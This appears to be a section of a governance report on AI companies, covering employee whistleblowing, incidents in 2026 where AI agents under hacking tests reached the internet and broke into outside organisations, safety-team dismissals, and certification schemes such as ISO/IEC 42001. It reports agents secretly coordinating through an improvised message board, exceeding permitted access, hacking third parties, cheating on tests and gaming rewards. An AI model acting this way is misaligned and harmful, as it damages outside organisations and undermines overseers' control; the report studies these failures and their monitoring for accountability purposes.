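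Much of what outsiders know about speaking up at these companies therefore comes from campaigners and journalists. AIWI, a nonprofit that seeks better protection for AI employees, has interviewed current and former staff. According to its appeal *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, many did not know, understand or trust their employer's internal reporting system. One found it uncomfortable even to ask how the system worked. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using it, rather than dismissal. A ban on retaliation may not remove such fears, since it is hard to prove that a report led to a duller project or a missed promotion. But people who talk to an organisation for whistleblowers are more likely than most to have had a bad experience.

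*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Of those asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing shares in the company. These reasons are plausible, particularly where shares make up much of an employee's pay.

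The 82% figure warrants much less confidence. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the figure includes people who kept quiet about an exaggerated product demonstration as well as those who kept quiet about a dangerous flaw. It also includes people who stayed silent only once, however often they spoke up at other times. 54% said they had stayed silent more than once.

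The companies' own answers are more reassuring. In those published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), one company listed eight places where employees could take a concern, including their manager, a board member, an outside body and a public authority. But the interviews suggest that many employees have not read such lists, and that some who know the channels would still hesitate to use them.

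AIWI is also running a survey that could fill part of the gap. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey, developed with Coventry University, asks what concerns people have, what stops them from speaking up, which channels they could use and how their employer evaluates reports. AIWI plans to publish a report but will not compare or rank the companies.

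The survey's design shows how hard it is to combine anonymity with reliable data. Respondents can skip any question and don't have to name their employer, which protects them but makes the results difficult to interpret. To keep out impostors, AIWI asks questions that only insiders should be able to answer and looks for suspicious patterns in how people complete the survey. It promises to collect no metadata, but also says that it will monitor metadata about completion. This contradiction might deter cautious employees at companies that investigate leaks, and the most cautious may have the most sensitive concerns.

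Journalists can sometimes reach such people. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, but a reporter's sources, like a campaigner's, are not a random sample. Anonymous staff surveys like those used to measure safety climate in other industries would better show what ordinary employees think.

Companies could also publish how often employees use internal channels and what happens to their reports. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, hoped for this when Anthropic released its whistleblowing policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* The number of reports would be hard to interpret on its own, as it is in aviation incident reporting, but a survey of whether staff trust the channel would make it easier.

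## What the incidents and dismissals of 2026 show

A survey can suggest how many employees keep quiet about a danger, but not where in a company a particular warning stopped, which case reports sometimes show. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that AI models under test had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems, much like the escape from the closed-network test described earlier. Because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, what they admit deserves more trust than how they explain it.

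### Three warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. AI agents worked on isolated machines but could fetch software packages from an internal server. They found ways to use that server to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

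On 26 August the company published OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. Together they give this sequence:

1. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board, and noticed forbidden internet access.
2. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and found the message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.
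3. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed the server, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt it.
4. On 7 July, the tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
5. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced a security incident. OpenAI got in touch the following day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe.
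6. On 19 July, another alert set off an investigation. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

Responders found the message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the board on 5 July and did not understand the significance of communication between the agents. The most important part of the warning seems not to have reached the people who could have acted on it, whereas before the Challenger launch, managers heard the engineers' objection and set it aside.

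The advice of 27 June may also have been an early case of treating a deviation as normal, because agents had been getting onto the internet for a month without obvious harm. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, so this is a guess.

The company's explanation, that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents, is believable. The responders repaired the compromised server on 5 July, as a security engineer would. Someone who studies how models behave might have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone were cooperating, and whether they would do so again on the repaired server. Keeping the agents contained required both kinds of knowledge, and it is doubtful that any one person was responsible for containment as a whole.

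OpenAI's remedies address the same gap. It promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The rule on restarting matters because the tests restarted two days after responders had discovered a serious compromise. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas the Challenger engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

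Under the new rule, staff will also stop some harmless runs, and those who have stopped several may become reluctant to stop the next. The company is developing software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

OpenAI also requires automated monitoring of the models' reasoning and actions in far more of its training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The company calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, it had improved its monitoring methods with hindsight, and the system may not recognise a different kind of incident. Outside reviewers later found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and the company has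 since expanded that monitoring.

### What the outside investigators could examine

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, also investigated the attack. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, took no payment for the assessment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. They state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

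The outside reviewers found that about 1,200 agents used the message board in the period they studied and that about 700 joined the attack. Their review concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so it did not cover the warnings in May and June. It also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The reviewers could therefore check the agents' behaviour but not the managers' conduct, which matters most for judging the company's governance.

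The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but as an expert assisting OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI says the repairs went through its usual safety governance, including the Safety Advisory Group and the safety committee of the foundation's board, but does not report what either body concluded. A short public statement from the committee on why the run continued after 27 June would be more informative than another description of its role.

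### Anthropic and the connection nobody checked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start examining its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found three incidents by the next. It began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic acted quickly once it started looking, but the earliest incident dated from April. The first two victims it reached had not noticed anything, so without OpenAI's announcement the break-ins might have stayed undiscovered for much longer.

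The tests ran in an environment built by Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew, though either could have tested the connection beforehand or watched the logs during the run.

This is the familiar problem in which two groups can each assume that the other has done a job. Here the groups were a customer and a supplier, so only a contract could assign duties between them. Anthropic does not say which company should have checked, but it wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in line with a "blameless postmortem", an inquiry that looks for causes without punishing individuals.

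A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave more detail about what had gone wrong. The company had relied largely on a single safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. It had carried out a major security drive in the spring and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but the drive missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. A company can evidently devote a lot of resources to safety and still overlook an area that nobody in particular is responsible for.

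Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Confirm before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed.
- Check that the task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way around it.
- State which systems the model may and may not touch, as an instruction and not as a description of the environment.
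- Monitor the run continuously and end it if the model leaves the permitted area.

These are requirements in the strict sense because someone can check whether each one is met. They would be stronger if Anthropic also published how often its partners passed.

### The fourth case and a corrected explanation

On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which had not yet begun its own investigation. Having to prepare records for an outsider can evidently expose a problem before the outsider reads them, an argument for audits that rarely appears in the theory. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

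Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss good evidence that their targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what it wrote.

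Anthropic's first explanation was both hasty and convenient. The July announcement contrasted Anthropic's incidents with OpenAI's, and a misconfigured network is less embarrassing for a developer than a model that behaves badly. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but the correction is also a reason to treat any company's first account of an incident as provisional.

METR's investigation at Anthropic has broader terms than the one at OpenAI. It was initially set to last eight weeks, with an option to extend, and it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

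Hiring a different tester would not have removed the problem entirely. On 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests, in which the model had internet access by design.

### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed in early August that Irregular had accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another organisation's service. Irregular described this as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Citing unnamed sources, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model had also changed the victim's internal systems.

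The public radio station WUWM (2026) reported that Meta would not give further details and noted that the statement came on the day Meta announced a new coding product. The timing may have been a coincidence. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) welcomed the company's openness about its preliminary findings but warned about the risks of using unreleased models internally with reduced safeguards.

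Google took longer to disclose its incidents. Its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, also in a test run by Irregular. Irregular says it notified the relevant AI companies in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, when the Wall Street Journal reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google had contacted the affected companies, and its model had stopped each time it became clear that the target was real. Both facts reflect well on Google, and it could have published them in August.

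| Company | Who ran the test environment | How the company found out | From break-in to public disclosure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Staff saw signs in May and June; an alert on 19 July led to the discovery | 10 days | Rules for escalating, stopping and restarting; wider monitoring |
| Anthropic, first three cases | Irregular | Its own review in July | Three to four months for the oldest | Real-time monitoring; new terms for partners |
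| Anthropic, fourth case | Irregular | Its own search in August | Seven to eight months | Much wider search; new tests of model behaviour |
| Meta | Irregular | Irregular notified the companies in late July | Unclear, but within about two weeks of the notice | Investigation still under way in August |
| Google | Irregular | Irregular notified the companies in late July | About four months | Irregular changed its testing process |

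The last four rows all stem from one supplier's mistake, so they are not independent evidence. They do show that three large customers had failed to confirm that the supplier's barriers worked. A source told Sabin's outlet, Axios, that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. Irregular says it has since fixed all the known problems.

The differences in speed also depend on the starting point. OpenAI looks fastest when measured from the break-in, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it from the public. Anthropic was slow when measured from the break-in, but took only six days after identifying its first three cases. Google took about seven weeks after Irregular notified it. Eleven days after Google's confirmation, all four companies signed the White House Accord, which calls for controls against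 this kind of intrusion but sets no deadline for telling the public.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The companies were inviting outsiders in, but on 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling such information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

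The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter states that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

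OpenAI rejects this. On 9 October it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not specify what the researchers had shared.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job may have been to talk to METR, and he may still have told it something he had no permission to share. Or the rules may have been so unclear that nobody could have done the job without breaking them. An outsider can't decide between these possibilities without knowing what the researchers passed on, to whom, and under what instructions.

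Under James Reason's test for a just culture, the fault would lie mainly with OpenAI's instructions if other employees who worked with METR routinely shared similar material, and dismissing three of them would not make the company's secrets safer. The company's case would be much stronger if the three had ignored a specific warning. So far OpenAI has investigated the matter, judged it and imposed the penalty itself, but the foundation's safety committee could examine the evidence and publish a conclusion without revealing the confidential material. Whistleblower laws may be of limited use, because they are designed mainly for reports to employers and public authorities, and METR is neither.

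The researchers fear that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI talked about them, have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. No survey has measured this effect, but it is plausible even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong has a good reason to tell an outside reviewer as little as possible, and a review that depends on such conversations would then miss more. The permission in Anthropic's agreement with METR addresses this problem, and would be even more useful if the agreement also specified what remains forbidden.

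### Safety and ethics teams that companies closed

The dismissals followed several years in which large technology companies closed or broke up safety and ethics teams. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 people in 2020. The company cut it to about seven in 2022 and dismissed the rest in March 2023, while building OpenAI's technology into its products. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules. Former members of the closed team said they had shown product designers how to apply those rules, and the office did not obviously replace that work.

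Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI. OpenAI set up a Superalignment team in July 2023 to study how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining members. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

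The closures are weaker evidence than they may seem. Companies usually say they are moving specialists closer to the products, and embedded specialists can be more effective than a central team that nobody consults. The effect of a closure depends on whether the team's tasks, money and authority moved with its members, and outsiders rarely learn enough to tell. If a central team could delay a release and its former members can only advise their new managers, the company has lost a check even if no employee has left.

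The Superalignment team is the clearest case, because OpenAI had promised it a specific resource and Leike, one of its leaders, publicly described a shortage. He was leaving in a dispute, so his account gives only one side, but he was better placed than almost anyone to know whether the team was short.

### When companies stopped work for safety

Some decisions point the other way. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. However, it told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face.

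According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety. The company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, had committed it to pausing once a model reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release.

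OpenAI kept a written commitment when doing so was expensive, which counts against the view that companies never keep voluntary commitments under competition. But this is a single case, and OpenAI alone decided when the threshold applied, how much work to stop and when to resume. The White House official's statement supports OpenAI's account that it delayed the release, but the public has only OpenAI's word for the extent of the pause in training.

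Anthropic had stopped work before the incidents came to light. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than a tenth of the environments as faulty and kept them out of use until they were repaired. After the incidents it also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

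On 31 August, Anthropic described a three-day rollback, a small sacrifice, and a month-long freeze, a substantial one in a close race. The company had an obvious interest in showing that it had been careful, so its account may be selective. But the account includes the unflattering detail that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer than necessary. OpenAI's staff made a similar misjudgement on 27 June. In both companies, the software raised a correct warning and a person decided it could wait, so more monitoring will not help much unless someone also checks how staff handle the alerts.

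Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause in February, the same month as the rollback, which shows that a company can weaken its policy while acting cautiously. Judging Anthropic requires looking at both its published policy and its actions, including the rollback and the freeze.

### Why a count of incidents misleads

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen. OpenAI's experience shows that a warning can reach a security team and go no further, and Anthropic's shows that a supplier and a customer can both fail to check a barrier. Other companies can look for the same gaps without waiting for statistics. For example, they can ask who may restart a test after an incident and whether that is written down.

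Cases cannot show how common these failures are. Anthropic's first review found six runs that had attacked outside systems among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A wider search brought the total to seven among roughly 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The rate fell so far because the wider search added only one such run but took in huge numbers of transcripts that had little to do with hacking. Neither figure measures how often a model attacks outside systems when it has a hacking task and an open connection, which is what someone planning such a test would want to know.

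The cases also cannot show which governance structure works best. If a tester at another company noticed an open connection in May and a manager closed it that afternoon, there was no break-in and probably no public report. Without such cases for comparison, nobody can say whether a chief risk officer or an internal audit team would have changed the outcome at OpenAI.

Ranking companies by number of incidents also penalises openness, because the count partly depends on how hard each company looked. Anthropic would come last, but it has disclosed four cases, searched hundreds of millions of records for more and published a long criticism of its own models. Google issued a short statement about three cases after a newspaper had found out, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accused it in its headline of keeping quiet for months. Still, candour does not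 prove safety. Anthropic's models did break into those systems, and its thorough search came after the damage.

According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, so the well-known cases are a small and probably unrepresentative selection. Comparisons would be fairer if every company had to search the same kinds of records, use the same definition of an incident and publish how many records it had searched. If companies also had to disclose a break-in within a fixed time of learning about it, they would gain much less by waiting until a journalist asked.

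## How certification of AI organisations and systems works

In certification, an outsider checks an organisation, a product or a person against a published standard. This can happen before any harm occurs, whereas the independent investigations that METR wants for the most serious incidents come afterwards. An external audit is any outside examination of whether claims are true or controls work, and it may end in a report without a certificate.

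Anthropic had held a certificate for its management of AI for about a year when the earliest of its four break-ins happened. It would be easy to misread this as proof that the certificate was wrong, but it covered how the company manages risk, not whether every test network was sealed.

### From the standard to the certificate

The certificate that AI companies advertise most follows ISO/IEC 42001. Two Geneva-based bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published this standard in December 2023. ISO does not inspect companies or award certificates itself, as the think tank CEPA explains. Private certifiers do that, in much the same cycle for all management standards:

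1. A standards body publishes requirements that an auditor can check.
2. The company decides which products and teams the certificate should cover, sets up the required procedures and audits itself.
3. The certifier reads the documents, then interviews staff and examines a sample of records to see whether the company follows its own procedures.
4. Once the company has dealt with any serious failures, the certifier issues a certificate, normally for three years.
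5. The certifier returns at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit, and audits the whole system again before the certificate expires.
6. If the company falls seriously short or refuses an audit, the certifier suspends the certificate. If the company still does not fix the problem, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows what it covers.

Auditors examine only a sample, so they can miss a great deal. In the earlier example of 40 network tests, someone had switched off the logging in six. An auditor who picked five tests at random would miss all six about 42% of the time, and one who picked ten would miss them about 15% of the time. Certifiers acknowledge this, as in a certificate for Google's quality management, where EY CertifyPoint, part of the accounting firm EY, cites the limits of sampling and warns that the document gives no assurance about how well the company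 performs.

Certifiers are themselves checked through accreditation, the formal recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial. A national body usually grants it. According to Anthropic (2025), the company's certifier was Schellman Compliance, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States. Accreditation bodies also assess one another under international agreements.

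The British accreditation body, UKAS, sends assessors to watch certifiers at work. When it began accrediting certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, it did this in the UK, the US, China and India. The first group had seven certifiers, including Schellman, and another 12 were applying. Watching an audit is a reasonable way to find out whether the audit team asks sensible questions, but the assessors cannot repeat every audit they did not watch.

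Certifiers also have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. It adds to the general rules for certifiers by specifying what auditors of AI management must know. The standard sets the level of expertise for each role because the market is so new, according to BSI's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification*. BSI is both the UK's national standards body and a large certifier. When it received its own accreditation, it warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*. BSI profits if buyers insist on accredited certifiers, but the warning is fair because unaccredited firms can also sell certificates.

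The main weakness of the certification chain is that the company chooses and pays its certifier, so a certifier that withdraws a certificate loses a client.

### Management systems, products and people

Certificates for a management system, a product and a person support different conclusions, as the hiring platform from the start illustrates:

| What the certifier examines | Example of a scheme | What a certificate would show | What could still go wrong |
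|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | The maker has assigned responsibility for fairness and reviews the work | The platform ranks applicants unfairly anyway |
| Product or service | IEEE CertifAIEd, Digital Trust Label | The platform met set criteria when an assessor examined it | The maker changes it, or an employer misuses it |
| Person | IEEE CertifAIEd's authorised assessors | Someone has the training to judge such systems | Their employer ignores their advice |

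IEEE, an international association of engineers, runs the IEEE CertifAIEd programme, whose criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The IEEE Standards Association reported that 167 people in 28 countries had become authorised assessors, which is not many for a technology in such wide use. The Standards Association has also published a joint specification with other groups, and the specification's headings are similar to the requirements of the EU's expert group.

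The Digital Trust Label is a Swiss scheme aimed at ordinary users. According to the OECD's *Digital Trust Label*, a digital service earns the label only after an external auditor has examined it against a catalogue of criteria.

Product certificates address the question most buyers care about, but their criteria are harder to write. Ema, Sato and colleagues point out in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) that everyone involved must agree on a definition of fairness before an audit can test for it. For the hiring platform, fairness could mean that equally qualified men and women have the same chance of an interview, or that the platform makes mistakes about both equally often, and a system can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other.

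### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company must have an AI policy, assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, audit itself and have senior management review the results. The standard also lists 38 controls. A company chooses those that fit its risks and must justify each omission in writing. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Two certified companies may therefore have quite different safeguards.

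Senior management must assign responsibilities and make sure staff know them, and someone must report to management on how well the system works. Unlike the standard arrangement in the EU code of practice, these rules do not require a risk executive who is separate from research. A responsibility matrix could satisfy them.

One control requires the company to set up a process for people to raise concerns about its role in an AI system at any stage of the system's life. Accompanying guidance recommends confidentiality or anonymity, qualified staff with the power to investigate, escalation to management and protection from reprisals. This guidance is sound but not binding, so a company can meet the control in other ways.

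Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* (2026) lists the evidence companies usually prepare, including an inventory of AI systems, risk registers, test records, human oversight procedures and supplier controls. Bright Defense sells help with this preparation, so it has an interest in making it sound necessary. For the closed-network test, an auditor might ask to see the rule, the name of the person accountable for it and the records of recent checks, and might ask an operator how to report a concern. The auditor would not normally try to break out of the network.

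Another control requires a company to divide responsibilities between itself, its partners, its suppliers and its customers. It is directly relevant to what went wrong at Anthropic, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked that the test environment was offline. An auditor who asked which company was responsible for checking might have found the gap, but only if the certificate covered such tests and the auditor's sample included one.

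### Which AI companies hold certificates

CEPA names six large holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and calls the standard AI's "first global trust mark". The certificates differ in what they cover:

| Company | What the certificate covers | Certifier, where named |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe, as announced in November 2024 | Not named |
| Anthropic | Its AI management system | Schellman |
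| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Not named |
| IBM | The management system for its Granite language models | Not named |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models, Security Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot | Mastermind |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models | Not named |

These details come mostly from the companies' own announcements, such as those of IBM and Microsoft (2025). The list is incomplete. Snowflake, Salesforce and ServiceNow also have certificates, and the consulting firm BCG said in January 2026 that it was among the first 100 organisations worldwide to get one.

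The same model can fall under two companies' certificates. Microsoft's certificate includes the OpenAI models it offers through Azure, while OpenAI's covers OpenAI's own products. A customer who buys access through Microsoft needs to check Microsoft's certificate, since the two companies may run the model with different safeguards.

Companies also tend to display certificates next to badges that mean something else. The "Our accreditations" section of OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page includes ISO certificates, an accounting-style examination of data security called SOC 2, and a Cloud Security Alliance badge that the company earned by assessing itself. None is an accreditation in the strict sense, because OpenAI does not certify others.

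The scope of certification can vary between one company's products. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists three security and privacy schemes. Six of the eight business products fall under all three, but ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence fall under only two. The table does not list ISO/IEC 42001, so a buyer who wants to know whether the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a particular product has to ask for the certificate.

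### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act makes a check compulsory, but often lets the maker carry it out. The check is called a conformity assessment, and the procedure depends on the type of system:

- Makers of most stand-alone systems, including tools for hiring and for judging whether people can repay a loan, assess themselves.
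- Makers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need an outside assessor called a notified body, unless they have fully applied recognised European standards. In that case they may choose to assess themselves.
- Makers of AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, follow the existing procedure for the product, which often involves a notified body.

In a self-assessment, the maker of the hiring platform would check that its quality management system meets Article 17, that its technical documents show that the platform complies, and that it developed the platform as described in those documents. It would then sign a declaration, attach the CE mark found on many European products, and register the platform in an EU database. No outsider needs to check the platform before it goes on sale, though authorities may inspect it later.

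Self-assessment is a curious choice for a tool whose fairness a rejected applicant has almost no way to check. The Act's preamble says that outside certifiers had little experience with such systems, and presents their limited role as suitable for an initial phase. That was a fair description when legislators wrote it, but self-assessment gives certifiers less opportunity to gain that experience.

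A certificate from a notified body lasts at most four years for a stand-alone system and five for AI in a product. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, do not go through conformity assessment. Their makers have separate duties, which the code of practice describes.

In July 2026 the European standards bodies published the first standard for the EU AI Act, which covers quality management for makers of high-risk systems. Once the Commission formally recognises it, regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the Act it covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption. CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

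### The market for lemons

Laws set a minimum, and a company that exceeds it may gain nothing by doing so. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a problem that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970 and called the "market for lemons", after the American slang for a bad used car.

Suppose buyers would pay €150 for a carefully tested AI product and €100 for a poorly tested one, but cannot tell them apart. If half the products are carefully tested, buyers will offer about €125. A maker who spends €130 on a carefully tested product then loses money, so it cuts the testing or leaves the market. Buyers eventually notice that only poorly tested products remain, and the price falls to €100. Careful makers and their buyers would both have been better off if the makers could have proved that their products were well tested.

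Publishing more information may not solve the problem. A company that publishes the weaknesses of its product reveals them to competitors, regulators and people who might sue, while a rival that keeps quiet avoids this. Buyers also have little reason to trust documents that nobody has checked.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people in venture capital. Of these, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 27% thought their firm had expertise in the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small, and investors may say they value responsibility without paying for it, but the results suggest that even professional investors find these practices hard to judge.

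### The comparison of ten instruments

To find out whether existing schemes already provide a useful signal, Papakonstantinou and colleagues scored ten of them, choosing examples of different types. Four of their measures matter most for certification:

| Instrument | Real-world impact | Assurance | Whole life of the system | Signal to the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation and assessment tools | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
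| OECD principles and guidance | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| US risk management framework (NIST) | Partial | Partial | Strong | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Strong | Strong | None |
| HELM Safety, a set of tests from Stanford | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
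| IEEE CertifAIEd | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Companies' own toolkits | Partial | None | Partial | None |

They conclude that the instruments check processes well, but that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it is meant to serve. A company could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the American framework and still sell a product that benefits none of those people.

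That conclusion is convincing, but some of the scores are not. ISO/IEC 42001 gets "none" as a market signal, although the largest AI companies advertise their certificates and, according to Bright Defense, business customers increasingly ask for them. The AI Act gets "strong" for assurance, although most makers of high-risk systems may assess themselves. The paper also refers to eight measures but lists only seven. The explanations for the scores are in a separate annex, and other reviewers might well have scored the documents differently.

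The paper comes from the Digital Trust Council, whose founder, Catherine Feldman, co-wrote it. She leads a collaboration to develop certifications for trustworthy AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Catherine Feldman*. The paper endorses no particular scheme, but an organisation that develops certificates was unlikely to conclude that the existing ones are sufficient.

### Certifying outcomes in tiers

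Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose a certificate with several levels. For the lowest, an independent body would verify evidence that responsible companies already produce, such as safety tests, incident records and monitoring logs. Higher levels would require increasingly strong evidence that the system does some good in use. The researchers borrow the idea of levels from LEED, a rating system for green buildings, and the idea of ranking evidence from medicine.

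The hiring platform might earn the lowest level by showing that its maker tests for bias and investigates complaints. For a higher level, an independent body might compare employers that use the platform with similar employers that do not, to see whether qualified applicants from disadvantaged groups get more interviews when the platform is used. This comparison would be far more informative than minutes from an ethics committee.

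It would also be much harder. Employers who buy such a platform may already care more about fair hiring than those who don't, so the comparison could attribute the effects of that concern to the software. People also want different things from the platform. An employer may count faster hiring as the benefit, while applicants want a fair hearing. The proposal would let the affected communities help define benefit, but it sets no thresholds for any level and does not settle what happens when those communities disagree with the customer.

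Outcome evidence is least useful for the most severe risks. A hiring platform makes thousands of decisions, so its effects show up quickly. But a model that could help someone build a weapon may go years without doing so, and a clean record would be weak evidence that it is safe. Certifiers therefore have to judge the safeguards against such risks before there are any outcomes to measure.

### How much a certificate should change a buyer's mind

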